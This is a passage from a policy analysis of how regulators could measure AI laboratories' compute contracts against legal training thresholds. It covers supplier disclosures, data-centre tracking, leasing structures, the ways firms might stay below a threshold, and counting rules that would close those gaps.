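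Legal definitions of training compute can raise the total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, but they note that a recital to the EU's AI Act also includes generating synthetic data and later fine-tuning. Computing capacity that appears under research spending in a company's accounts could therefore count as training under EU law.

More capacity doesn't necessarily mean a larger run, either. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The upper limit on run size is still useful because a laboratory can choose to approach it. A laboratory without customers can put its whole capacity into a single run once its experiments are finished.

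### Chips, megawatts and years

Announcements seldom provide every input the formula requires. Anthropic's deals include up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon chips, about 3.5 gigawatts of Google chips and the original $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, according to InterCapital. Adding these together requires assumptions about chips and prices.

The number of chips is the easiest figure to convert into training compute, provided the announcement names the chip model. Megawatts measure the electricity a data centre can draw, and SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each chip sustains 10^15 FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak, they could complete 10^26 FLOP in 24 days.

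The conversion from power to computing changes with each generation of chips. OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million over the same period. Power rose about tenfold and computing about seventeenfold, so each megawatt supplied nearly twice as much computing as before. A threshold set in megawatts would therefore allow more computing as chips improve, even if electricity prices and rents stayed the same.

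A regulator needs to know a contract's length to interpret its dollar total, although length alone doesn't measure scale. Length can also affect the price, though perhaps only slightly. In October 2026 a Chinese provider quoted 84,000 yuan a month for a group of H100s on a five-year lease, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. Another quote that month, for a one-year lease, was 87,000 yuan. The five-year price is about $2 per GPU-hour, so the price in the worked example was still being quoted in at least one market.

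### OpenAI's contract with Cerebras

In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to rent 750 megawatts of computing capacity from the chipmaker Cerebras in stages through 2028. People familiar with the deal valued it at more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). At H100 prices, $10 billion would buy 7.2 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 72 training runs at California's threshold.

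OpenAI bought the capacity from Cerebras to run its models rather than train them. The companies announced that it would shorten the models' response times. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer to speed up inference, the process by which a trained model produces answers, according to The Decoder's *Cerebras closes $1 billion funding round at $23 billion valuation*.

By April, the reported value of OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras had doubled. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* describes an agreement worth more than $20 billion, under which OpenAI must buy 750 megawatts and may expand to 2 gigawatts by 2030. Converting the dollar value into training runs would now give at least 144 runs, although the committed capacity had not changed. Counting the option would add 1.25 gigawatts that OpenAI may never buy.

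Little of this capacity was available at first. As of 30 September 2026, Cerebras had $26.1 billion of remaining performance obligations, the value of signed contracts it had yet to deliver, much of it from the OpenAI deal. Its cloud and services revenue for the quarter was $144.9 million, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters*. At that pace, delivery would take about 45 years. Cerebras plans to expand much faster, but suppliers may not deliver what they announce.

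Machines bought to answer users could also contribute to training. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference, because the model must attempt a task before it can learn from the attempt. A regulator therefore shouldn't ignore these machines altogether, but treating the whole contract as seventy-two possible training runs would greatly exaggerate its relevance.

### Total value, annual value and capacity today

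Halden Labs, the hypothetical laboratory with a four-year contract, pays $400 million a year for chips that are already running. Suppose two other hypothetical companies sign contracts. Tarn AI agrees to pay $5 billion over five years, with annual payments starting at $200 million and rising by $400 million each year. Corrie Systems signs a one-year, $1.2 billion contract that starts in six months. All three pay $2 per H100-hour.

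| Company | Total value | Average per year | Annual rate today | Time to 10^26 FLOP on today's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden Labs | $1.6 billion | $400 million | $400 million | About 127 days |
| Tarn AI | $5 billion | $1 billion | $200 million | About 253 days |
| Corrie Systems | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $0 | Cannot start |

A different company ranks first on each measure. A test that requires more than $500 million in total contracts covers all three companies, so it is a good early warning but a poor way to decide whom to inspect first. A test that requires an average of $500 million a year misses Halden, which could begin training today and can reach the compute threshold sooner than Tarn. A test of current capacity alone would miss Corrie, which could complete the same run in about six weeks once its contract starts.

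Anthropic's figures show the same effect on a much larger scale. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware reaches $782–807 billion by adding up every deal named in the prospectus, which mixes minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates. The five deals with the largest stated amounts average $103 billion a year. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $18 billion a year, less than a fortieth of the Tom's Hardware total.

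### What each unit can show about intentions

| Unit | What it can show | What a regulator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | The size of the commitment and a rough limit on training | Price, signing date, payment schedule and exit rights |
| Chips | How fast a run could go | The model of chip, how the chips are connected, and how long the laboratory can use them |
| Megawatts | The physical scale of the computing | The generation of chips, and the date when power is available |
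| Years | How long the laboratory expects to need capacity | The amount available in each year |

None of these units indicates how the chips will be used. Anthropic describes its computing as one resource shared across all its work, so it can presumably move capacity from answering customers' questions to training without signing a new contract. A developer's business is a better guide. SSI has no customers, so if it receives the tenfold increase in computing that it expects, the chips will almost certainly go to research or training, though it would still be unclear whether SSI plans one very large run or thousands of experiments.

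A company that rents only a few thousand chips may still be trying to match the best models in the world. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. A company with a gigawatt of computing capacity may use most of it to run a chatbot rather than to train models.

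## Where compute deals are disclosed and how they can be checked

A regulator needs to know a compute contract's price, dates and exit rights to estimate how much training it might support. Private laboratories rarely publish these terms, but their suppliers sometimes must, because many companies that sell or rent out AI chips are publicly traded and have to report regularly to investors. These reports describe the seller's future income, so they contain little about what a customer intends to train.

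### What listed suppliers must report

A company listed in the United States files a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events, including signing a material contract outside its ordinary business. A contract is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Renting out chips is ordinary business for a cloud company, but the company must still disclose a contract on which it substantially depends. It may black out sensitive terms in any copy it files.

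Whether a contract is material depends on the seller's size. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, had revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025, so a contract worth several billion dollars plainly matters to its investors. Alphabet could sign the same contract and reasonably treat it as too small to mention. SSI reportedly does its research on Google's chips, so securities law may never require disclosure of its main compute contract.

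Quarterly and annual reports also give the seller's remaining performance obligations, which are the value of contracted services not yet delivered. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) puts its total at $98.8 billion on 31 March 2026. CoreWeave expected to earn 36% of that within two years, 39% in the two years after, and the rest by early 2033. The total excludes money that CoreWeave expects to lose through late delivery or service credits. CoreWeave doesn't break the total down by customer, so a sharp rise shows that somebody has signed a large contract but doesn't identify them.

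Companies often prefer to quote their "backlog", which is larger than their remaining performance obligations. CoreWeave's backlog includes these obligations plus other amounts that it expects to become revenue (Fortune, 2025). At the end of 2025, its backlog was $66.8 billion and its remaining performance obligations were $60.7 billion.

Accounting rules require a listed company to report the share of revenue from any customer that provides at least 10%, but not the customer's name. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* identifies Microsoft as the source of 67% of that year's revenue. The next quarterly report lists only "Customer A" at 45% and "Customer B" at 20%, and states that the letters may refer to different companies from one report to the next. The rules also cover only revenue already earned, so a laboratory with a large contract starting next year wouldn't appear.

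Listed companies must also describe the main risks to their business, and these passages can be more informative than the accounts. CoreWeave, for example, warns investors that it depends on a few customers and gives the maximum that OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to pay under a recent order.

### CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI

In March 2025, CoreWeave announced that OpenAI would pay it up to $11.9 billion for computing. Capacity Media's *CoreWeave inks $12bn deal with OpenAI* reported that OpenAI would also invest in CoreWeave by acquiring $350 million of its stock. CoreWeave's later accounts list $350 million of shares issued that month to an unnamed "strategic customer", almost certainly OpenAI given the amount and date. But the accounts record the shares as a non-cash "contract incentive", so OpenAI seems to have received them for signing the contract rather than bought them, which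 amounts to a discount of about 3%.

A second contract, worth up to $4 billion through 2029, followed in May. CoreWeave disclosed it in a filing on 15 May, according to *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025).

CoreWeave and OpenAI signed a third order on 23 September 2025. In a press release two days later, CoreWeave (2025) valued it at up to $6.5 billion, bringing the total to about $22.4 billion, and said that OpenAI would use it to train its most advanced models. The Form 8-K from CoreWeave (2025) identifies the customer as OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which a regulator would need to know to match the contract with other records. It also lists an end date of 31 May 2031 and the conditions under which OpenAI must pay, which are that CoreWeave delivers working capacity and that neither company ends the contract early.

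A maximum price and an end date don't show when the computing starts. According to the annual report, CoreWeave's contracts generally begin either on a fixed date or when it delivers the capacity. Spread evenly, OpenAI's payments would come to $100 million a month if they began in January 2026, or about $123 million a month if they began a year later. Neither figure shows how many chips OpenAI gets or where they are.

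The annual report's passage on large customers gives an amount only for the $6.5 billion order, which is less than a third of the announced total. To add up OpenAI's commitments, a reader has to find the other two amounts in earlier documents. *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous collection, quotes one of them, a filing that gives October 2030 as the first contract's end date.

Compute contracted for one stated purpose can also be used for another. CoreWeave's annual report says that its data centres can be used for either training or inference, and that customers can move capacity between the two as their needs change.

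### What SpaceX had to disclose

SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, has published much clearer terms. Its May 2026 prospectus disclosed the monthly price and the 90-day exit clause in its contract with Anthropic, which was still a private company. The total in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the sum of the payments through May 2029 if neither side leaves early.

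In June, SpaceX disclosed a second contract, under which Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in total. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google could terminate the contract if SpaceX failed to provide access to the chips by 30 September. A regulator can use a deadline like this to tell when a customer expects to start computing.

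The Next Web (2026) cites an estimate that SpaceX's rental contracts amount to more than $80 billion of "committed" revenue through 2029. More than half of that comes from the Anthropic contract, even though that contract has a 90-day exit clause.

### Newer laboratories with little revenue

In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, announced one of the largest compute deals by a young laboratory. It committed to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's forthcoming Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027, to train models and run its products. The companies disclosed the capacity and start date but declined to say how much Nvidia had invested in the lab as well, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). The lab had released one product and had about 120 employees, according to an unnamed source close to the company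 for the staff figure.

The announcement is strong evidence of Thinking Machines' frontier ambition, since few laboratories have any use for a gigawatt, but weaker evidence of a binding compute commitment. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't provide terms, so outsiders can't tell what Thinking Machines would owe if it took only half the capacity. Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI also began with a gigawatt target but shrank to $30 billion.

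Thinking Machines also rents from Google. An April 2026 agreement gives it access to machines with Nvidia's GB300 chips for research and training, according to *Google Cloud expands AI deal with Thinking Machines Lab* (Mitchell, 2026). This capacity is available well before the Nvidia systems, so it may better indicate what the laboratory could train in 2026.

Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-source models, signed a contract with SpaceXAI in June 2026. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), after an initial period Reflection would pay $150 million a month from 1 July through 2029 for GB300 chips and other hardware at the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. At the earlier price of $2 per H100-hour, each monthly payment would buy slightly more than 10^26 FLOP if Reflection spent it all on a single training run.

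Reports disagree about when this contract ends. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026), citing Bloomberg, gives May 2029. But the 35 monthly payments through that date would total only $5.25 billion. Reaching the $6.3 billion in the headline would take 42 payments, which would run to December 2029. The later date is probably right, and May 2029 may come from SpaceX's contract with Anthropic. A regulator with a copy of the contract could check the end date directly.

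A month later, Reflection signed a $1 billion contract with another cloud company, Nebius. Reflection co-founder Ioannis Antonoglou said the capacity would help the company train larger models, according to The Tech Capital. The two contracts total about $7.3 billion, but neither supplier's accounts would show that combined figure.

Suppliers sometimes name a laboratory as a customer without disclosing the size of its deal. CoreWeave named World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional environments, among its new customers in early 2026. On the same earnings call, it said that ten customers had each committed to spend at least $1 billion, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). A list of those ten would be a poor guide to frontier developers, because Jane Street, a trading firm, added $6 billion of capacity that quarter.

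### How much capacity has arrived

CoreWeave regularly reports how much power it has secured for its data centres and how much they are using. The figures below come from the annual report, The Energy Mag (2026) and Alpha Spread's summary of an earnings call.

| Date | Contracted power | Active power | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2.9 gigawatts | 0.59 gigawatts | 20% |
| December 2025 | 3.1 gigawatts | 0.85 gigawatts | 27% |
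| June 2026 | 3.7 gigawatts | 1.5 gigawatts | 41% |

Most of the gap reflects CoreWeave's original plan to open the sites over several years. But the company did report delays in late 2025, when an outside developer fell behind on several data centres. Alpha Spread attributes the delays to building construction, not a shortage of electricity. CoreWeave still added nearly 500 megawatts in the second quarter of 2026.

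CoreWeave is signing new contracts faster than it can deliver old ones. CoreWeave (2026) reported a backlog of about $104 billion at the end of June, excluding more than $25 billion of commitments signed in the following weeks. At the second quarter's rate of about $2.6 billion in revenue, the June backlog alone would take ten years to deliver.

One company's record can't give a failure rate for the industry, and CoreWeave is larger and more experienced than many of its rivals. The figures also don't show which customers were waiting. CoreWeave's published totals would look the same whether a particular laboratory's contract was fully running or had not yet started.

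### Counting data centres from above

Outsiders can check some construction without help from either company. Epoch AI finds large AI data centres through news reports and company statements, then studies satellite images and public documents such as building and generator permits. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on and around a building indicates how much power the site could use. Epoch AI uses that power figure to estimate the number of chips.

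Each step adds some error. Cooling units of similar size can differ in capacity, some are spares, and a developer may install them months before the chips arrive. Suppose the equipment at a site could support 200 to 400 megawatts. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of 48,000 GB300 chips per 100 megawatts, the site would have room for 96,000 to 192,000 chips, though none may have been installed yet. Permits help narrow the range, but they often describe what a developer is allowed to build, which can be more than it actually builds.

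Small clusters are even harder to check. Ten thousand GB300 chips could pass California's compute threshold in about four months, but they need only about 21 megawatts and could fit in part of an existing data centre. A tracker that focuses on the largest sites would probably miss them.

Even a perfect estimate of a building's chips doesn't show who is using them. SpaceX reports, in a prospectus passage quoted by Willison, training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting capacity there to Anthropic. Reflection joined them a month later. A satellite image wouldn't show Reflection's arrival or whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. Permits may not identify the user either. CoreWeave leases or licenses its existing sites from other companies, so the name on a permit could be the landlord's.

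### Documents a regulator could demand

A regulator with legal powers could get most of the missing information from the laboratory itself. It could require an executive to sign a declaration listing the laboratory's compute contracts and planned training runs, then ask for the contracts, invoices and audited computing costs. The FTC obtained confidential contracts in this way for its study of cloud partnerships.

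Suppose Halden Labs, the hypothetical company that spends $400 million a year on chips, declares that it has trained no model above 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, its contract covers about 23,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 operations in 127 days. Its invoices confirm that the chips arrived and that Halden paid for them, and an auditor could confirm the total. None of this contradicts the declaration, because thousands of small experiments would produce the same bills. The supplier's usage records could contradict it. If they showed that one job kept almost every chip busy for four months, the declaration would probably be false.

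Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed giving cloud companies a formal part in this kind of oversight. Governments already use private companies as intermediaries elsewhere. Airlines verify passengers' identities, and banks keep records that help the authorities detect money laundering. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers could do four things:

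- protect models and data from theft;
- keep records of how much computing each customer uses;
- verify customers' identities and some of what they report about their training; and
- in some cases, refuse service to a customer that breaks the rules.

Record keeping is the most useful of these for classifying laboratories. Providers already hold billing data and basic technical data about their machines. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use this data to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to count the compute a job used, without reading the customer's code. They accept that providers can't currently verify finer details, such as the type of training data, without access to the code and data.

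Distinguishing training from inference may be harder now than in 2024, because reinforcement learning involves so much inference. This matters less for a lab without customers, such as SSI.

### What has become law

Very little of this scheme is in force in the United States. The revoked Executive Order 14110 included reporting rules for developers and clusters. It also would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for this in January 2024 but doesn't seem to have finalized it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act impose duties on developers but don't require cloud companies to report on them.

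The European Union has gone further in demanding documents from developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its requests for information from providers of general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum lets the Commission fine a developer that has no revenue. These powers, like the EU's notification duty, may not apply to a laboratory that releases no models.

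### Secrecy, several suppliers and foreign clouds

Laboratories have good reasons to keep these documents private. A competitor could learn from a contract what a laboratory pays, and from usage records when its next model will be ready. A regulator doesn't need to publish any of this, and SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The regulator could also request only monthly totals of chip-hours and the size of the largest job, which would usually be enough for a first check. Heim and colleagues likewise favor collecting only high-level data.

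A cloud company sees only its own part of a customer's computing. Reflection has at least two suppliers, SpaceXAI and Nebius, so neither could report its total. If providers had to report only customers that passed 10^26 operations with them, a laboratory that used 6 × 10^25 with each of two providers would appear in neither report. A lower reporting threshold, such as 10^25, would let the regulator add the figures. The regulator would need each provider to record the customer's legal name in the same way, because a laboratory may sign contracts through several subsidiaries.

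Some developers, such as Google and SpaceXAI, train models in their own data centres, so there is no outside supplier to ask and there may be no contract or invoice for a training run. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight should cover this internal use too, because developers could otherwise avoid it by owning their machines.

Deals with foreign providers are the hardest to check. An American regulator can order an American laboratory to hand over its contract with a cloud company in Norway or Malaysia, but may have no power to make that company confirm it. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country could also push AI development towards countries with weaker ones, and conclude that several governments would need to adopt the scheme together. Until then, it seems best to ask both laboratories and domestic cloud companies. Laboratories can list suppliers beyond the regulator's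 reach, and the cloud companies can reveal laboratories it doesn't know about.

| Source | What it can prove | Delay | Coverage | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' announcement | That a deal exists in some form; sometimes the chips, power and start date | Usually days after signing | Deals that companies choose to publicize | Anyone |
| Seller's Form 8-K | A signed contract, often with its maximum value and end date | Four business days | Contracts important to a listed American seller | Anyone |
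| Seller's quarterly and annual reports | Total undelivered contracts and dependence on large customers | Weeks or months after the period ends | Listed sellers; customers often unnamed | Anyone |
| Satellite images and permits | That a site exists, and roughly how much power it could use | Days to months | Mainly the largest sites; not the tenant or the work | Anyone, though good images cost money |
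| Developer's declaration and contracts | Planned training, prices, delivery dates and exit rights | Whatever the law sets | All suppliers, including foreign ones, if the developer is honest | The regulator |
| Invoices and audited accounts | What the supplier delivered and what it cost | About a month for invoices, up to a year or more for audits | Bought and rented computing; weak for a developer's own data centres | The regulator and auditors |
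| Provider's usage records | How many chips worked together, and for how long | Potentially a few days | Providers within the regulator's reach, each with only its own share | The provider, and the regulator if the law allows |

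## How companies could stay below a threshold

A company can lower the figure measured against a threshold without giving up any chips. It may do so to escape a legal duty, but more often the lower figure is a side effect of an ordinary business aim, such as getting a cheaper loan or staying free to change suppliers. Regulators can rarely prove which it was, so a good counting rule should produce the same figure in both cases. Motive matters mainly when a regulator decides whether to impose a fine.

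Suppose Halden Labs, the hypothetical laboratory used earlier, now spends $1.35 billion a year on research, including $1.2 billion to rent GPUs under a four-year contract. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rent pays for about 68,000 H100s. The table shows four ways its figures could shrink.

| Route | Figure that falls | What stays the same | Rule that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the work equally among three affiliates | Research spending per company, from $1.35 billion to $450 million | The group's chips, staff and models | Add up all companies under common control, and formal partners |
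| Lease $2 billion of extra chips from a special-purpose vehicle instead of raising money to buy them | Chip purchases and capital raised, each $2 billion lower | The number of chips Halden can use | Count chips by who uses them, not who owns them |
| Relabel $400 million of research as customer service, or move it into another year | Research spending, from $1.35 billion to $950 million | The work itself, apart from any real delay | Define research by activity, require itemized accounts, and total any twelve months |
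| Replace the four-year contract with renewable 90-day ones | Compute commitment, from $4.8 billion to about $300 million | The chips running today | Count the annual rate of spending, and treat renewals as one contract |

### Splitting a laboratory into several companies

A $1 billion research spending test applied to each company separately would cover none of Halden's three affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who proposed a test at that level, raise this objection and reply that the law already has ways to look through corporate structures, and that an attempt to cheat would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

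The law has at least four ways to look past the formal separation between a company and its owners or affiliates. A court can "pierce the veil" and make owners answer for a company's debts. A bankruptcy court can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labor law can treat several businesses as a single employer if one management runs them together, and banking law applies its rules to companies under common control.

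The cited cases are less reassuring than the list. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man injured by a New York taxi sued an owner who had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies with two cabs each. The state's highest court held that the complaint didn't justify making the owner personally liable. In *Owens Corning* (2005), a federal appeals court overturned an order that had pooled a group's companies. The 1965 labor case is a closer match and more encouraging, because the Supreme Court treated commonly run radio stations as one employer when deciding whether their receipts passed the federal labor board's minimum.

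Courts can disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies, but a regulator shouldn't have to win a veil-piercing case before it can ask for a safety framework. It is simpler for the statute to require that affiliates' figures be added together, as California's SB 53 does for revenue. A replacement test would need the same rule for spending, capital and compute. Banking law offers a fairly precise definition of control, which includes holding 25% of a class of voting shares or choosing most of the directors.

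Common control doesn't cover two independent companies that build a model together. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) addresses this case by defining a developer in a way that can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. The definition depends on the agreement between them, so it applies even if neither company owns shares in the other.

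Adding up affiliates' spending can also wrongly classify companies as frontier developers. An investment fund might control two unrelated start-ups that each spend $600 million on research. Together they would pass a $1 billion threshold, although neither has access to the other's chips or models. A legislature could let such companies apply to be counted separately if they share no staff, computing or unpublished research.

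### A company that buys chips for a laboratory

Laboratories already lease chips from special-purpose vehicles on a very large scale. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* described one of the best-documented examples, a vehicle that would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for its Colossus 2 data centre. According to Verdict, the plan was for about $7.5 billion in equity, up to $12.5 billion in debt and a five-year lease.

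Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that has long backed Elon Musk, arranged the financing, and its fund, Valor Compute Infrastructure, bought the hardware. In one $5.4 billion transaction, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led $3.5 billion of the financing, according to tED magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*. Nvidia, which made the chips, also invested in the fund that bought them. An xAI subsidiary leased the hardware under a "triple net" lease, which generally means that the tenant pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance as well as rent. xAI used the hardware to train its Grok models.

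xAI's reported motive was financial. It wanted to own most of its data centres but couldn't fully fund the plan, according to *Musk’s xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025), which cites The Information. The vehicle's lenders could take the chips if the rent stopped, but had no claim on xAI's other assets. xAI is unlikely to have been avoiding regulation, because no American AI safety law at the time set its threshold by capital raised or chips owned.

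A law that counted chip purchases, capital raised or compute commitments could produce very different figures for xAI. Its purchases would exclude the leased chips. Its capital raised could differ by as much as $20 billion, depending on whether the regulator followed the press, which included the leasing vehicle in xAI's funding round, or counted only money paid to xAI itself. The lease would count as a compute commitment, but Valor is a private firm and doesn't publish accounts like those that reveal a listed supplier's contracts.

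Details emerged in May 2026 because SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion*, found three leases in the prospectus, signed in October, January and April, with payments totaling close to $20 billion. Sriram puts the obligations at more than $20 billion. SpaceX guarantees the payments.

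SpaceX accounts for at least some of these transactions as "failed" sale-leasebacks. In an ordinary sale-leaseback, a company sells something it owns and rents it back. Here, the xAI subsidiary kept effective control of the chips, so SpaceX records a loan from Valor, secured by the chips. About $9 billion appears as debt. Roytburg infers that a normal lease would have kept the financing off SpaceX's balance sheet, but this is doubtful because American accounting rules require the renter to put most leases longer than a year on its balance sheet too.

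The accounting treatment still matters for a research spending test. Valor collected about $885 million from the leases in 2025. If a laboratory pays that sum as ordinary rent for research computing, all of it counts as research spending. If the laboratory accounts for the lease as a loan, part of the payment only reduces the debt, and the cost of the chips counts as research spending gradually, as they lose value. A laboratory could therefore fall above or below a $1 billion threshold depending on how it accounts for the same chips. A regulator could avoid the problem by valuing all the computing a laboratory uses for research at market rent, whoever owns the machines, much as New York's original RAISE Act did for final training runs.

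Two larger leasing deals followed in 2026. A company set up by a unit of Apollo bought chips and leased them to Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026). The chips were Google's TPUs, and The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) reports that the loan isn't on Anthropic's balance sheet. Miller's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (2026) describes a $40 billion lease that SpaceX arranged in October. Apollo will buy Nvidia chips in tranches and lease them to SpaceX for terms of about five years. Part of the rent is 5% of each tranche's cost. If SpaceX pays that every quarter, it will cover the full cost in five years, much as if it had bought the chips on credit. Leasing is due to start in the first half of 2027, so a regulator that counted all $40 billion at signing would overstate what SpaceX could use.

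These three arrangements, which a count of owned chips could miss, come to about $96 billion at their announced sizes.

A small laboratory might find this route harder. In the Anthropic deal, the chip designer Broadcom guaranteed two classes of notes, one of which pays 5.75% interest. Notes without the guarantee pay 8.5%. A new laboratory without a rich parent company or supplier to guarantee its debt might have to pay more than that, or might find no lenders at all. If it does find a guarantor, a regulator can ask to see that contract too.

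### Changing the label or the date

A laboratory near a research spending threshold could describe some of its research as customer support, or record the cost of research chips as a chatbot expense. Evidence from China suggests that companies do move expenses between categories when a threshold makes it worthwhile, although those companies wanted to be above it.

China taxes approved high-technology companies at 15% of profits instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales on research. From 2008 the minimum was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) used tax records to show that more companies reported spending just above each minimum than would be expected if it didn't exist. Other administrative expenses also dropped at the minimum,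 which suggests that companies had relabelled some of them as research. In the study's model, relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported research spending.

The Chinese result shows that the definition of research spending is flexible, so companies could move expenses out of that category as well as into it. But the 24.2% figure can't be applied to AI laboratories. A Chinese company could reach its threshold by doing more research, which it might have wanted to do anyway, whereas a frontier laboratory that did less research to stay under a threshold would be giving up its main purpose. The Chinese companies also stood to gain a large tax cut, while the laboratory would save the cost of writing a safety framework, which is probably small for a company that spends a billion dollars.

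An auditor would also ask questions if Halden attributed $400 million of computing to serving customers who paid it $15 million. That mismatch would be harder to challenge at a laboratory with a popular free chatbot. The American tax credit for research gives companies a reason to label more of their spending as research, so a regulator could compare a laboratory's declaration with its tax return. The two definitions of research won't match exactly, but the laboratory would need to explain a large gap.

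American companies also change their behaviour to stay below thresholds. Many disclosure and governance rules apply once a company's public float, the value of its shares held by outsiders, passes a threshold such as $75 million. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that companies clustered just below several such thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. They used this clustering to estimate that the rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. These costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

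The threshold in this study works in the same direction as an AI safety threshold, and the study concerns disclosure, which most of the proposed AI duties also involve. But its estimate comes mostly from much smaller companies, whose fixed costs for audits and lawyers are large relative to their size. For Halden, valued at $20 billion, 4.1% would be $820 million, far more than a safety framework could plausibly cost. A laboratory might still make some effort to avoid duties that could delay a model or expose its secrets.

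Companies can stay below a threshold more simply by changing when they spend money than by relabeling the spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $300 million in the first half of 2027, $600 million in each of the next two half-years, and $300 million in the second half of 2028. It spends $900 million in each calendar year, below a $1 billion threshold, but $1.2 billion in the twelve months from July 2027. This can easily happen by accident, since training projects don't follow the calendar. A rule that totals any twelve consecutive months covers the laboratory whether or not the timing was deliberate. The rule should also count computing when the laboratory uses it, because otherwise a supplier could help the laboratory stay below the threshold by sending a December invoice in January.

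### One long contract or many short ones

If Halden replaces its four-year contract with 90-day contracts, its compute commitment drops by about 94%. With 68,000 H100s it could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks, well within a single contract.

A contract's firm commitment can be much smaller than its total value. Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX was worth nearly $45 billion if it ran to May 2029, but Musk described it as "a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day cancellation notice thereafter", in a post quoted by Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. Six months at $1.25 billion a month comes to $7.5 billion. According to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*, his stated reason for the short lease was that SpaceX might want the capacity back, which is an ordinary commercial reason and came from the supplier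 rather than the laboratory.

The annual rate of $15 billion is a better guide to what Anthropic could use than either total. A regulator could also treat successive contracts with the same supplier as one, so that renewing every 90 days doesn't restart the count. But perhaps few laboratories would choose short contracts just to stay below a threshold, because the supplier can raise the price or refuse to renew, and many laboratories would rather pay for certainty than avoid some paperwork.

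### A laboratory the regulator has never heard of

Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about numbers is convincing for OpenAI or Google, because journalists, investors and competitors would notice if either split into three companies. The argument is weaker for small newcomers, which a threshold is partly meant to find, because a regulator can't notice a split in a company it doesn't know exists.

Two founders could split a training run among three obscure companies they own, none of which has filed a Form D. The first company would rent 25,000 H100s for 40 days, train a model with about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, and pass it to the second. The second and third would each continue training in turn on the same machines for another 40 days. Each company would pay about $48 million. Together they would use just over 10^26 operations, California's compute threshold, but each would use only about a third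 of that amount.

With a reporting threshold of 10^25 operations, the cloud company would have to give the regulator the names of all three customers. The customers might still look unrelated unless the company also had to report their ultimate owners. With that information, a clerk could probably spot the connection in a few minutes. A cloud company abroad might not report anything.

The law could also require any company that trains above 10^25 operations to sign a declaration naming its affiliates, its partners and the source of any unpublished model it started from. Founders could still lie, but they would risk a penalty for false statements instead of relying on a gap in the law. Honest founders would only have to fill in a short form, which matters because small companies can least afford lawyers to interpret a vague ban on "avoidance".

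### Counting rules that leave fewer gaps

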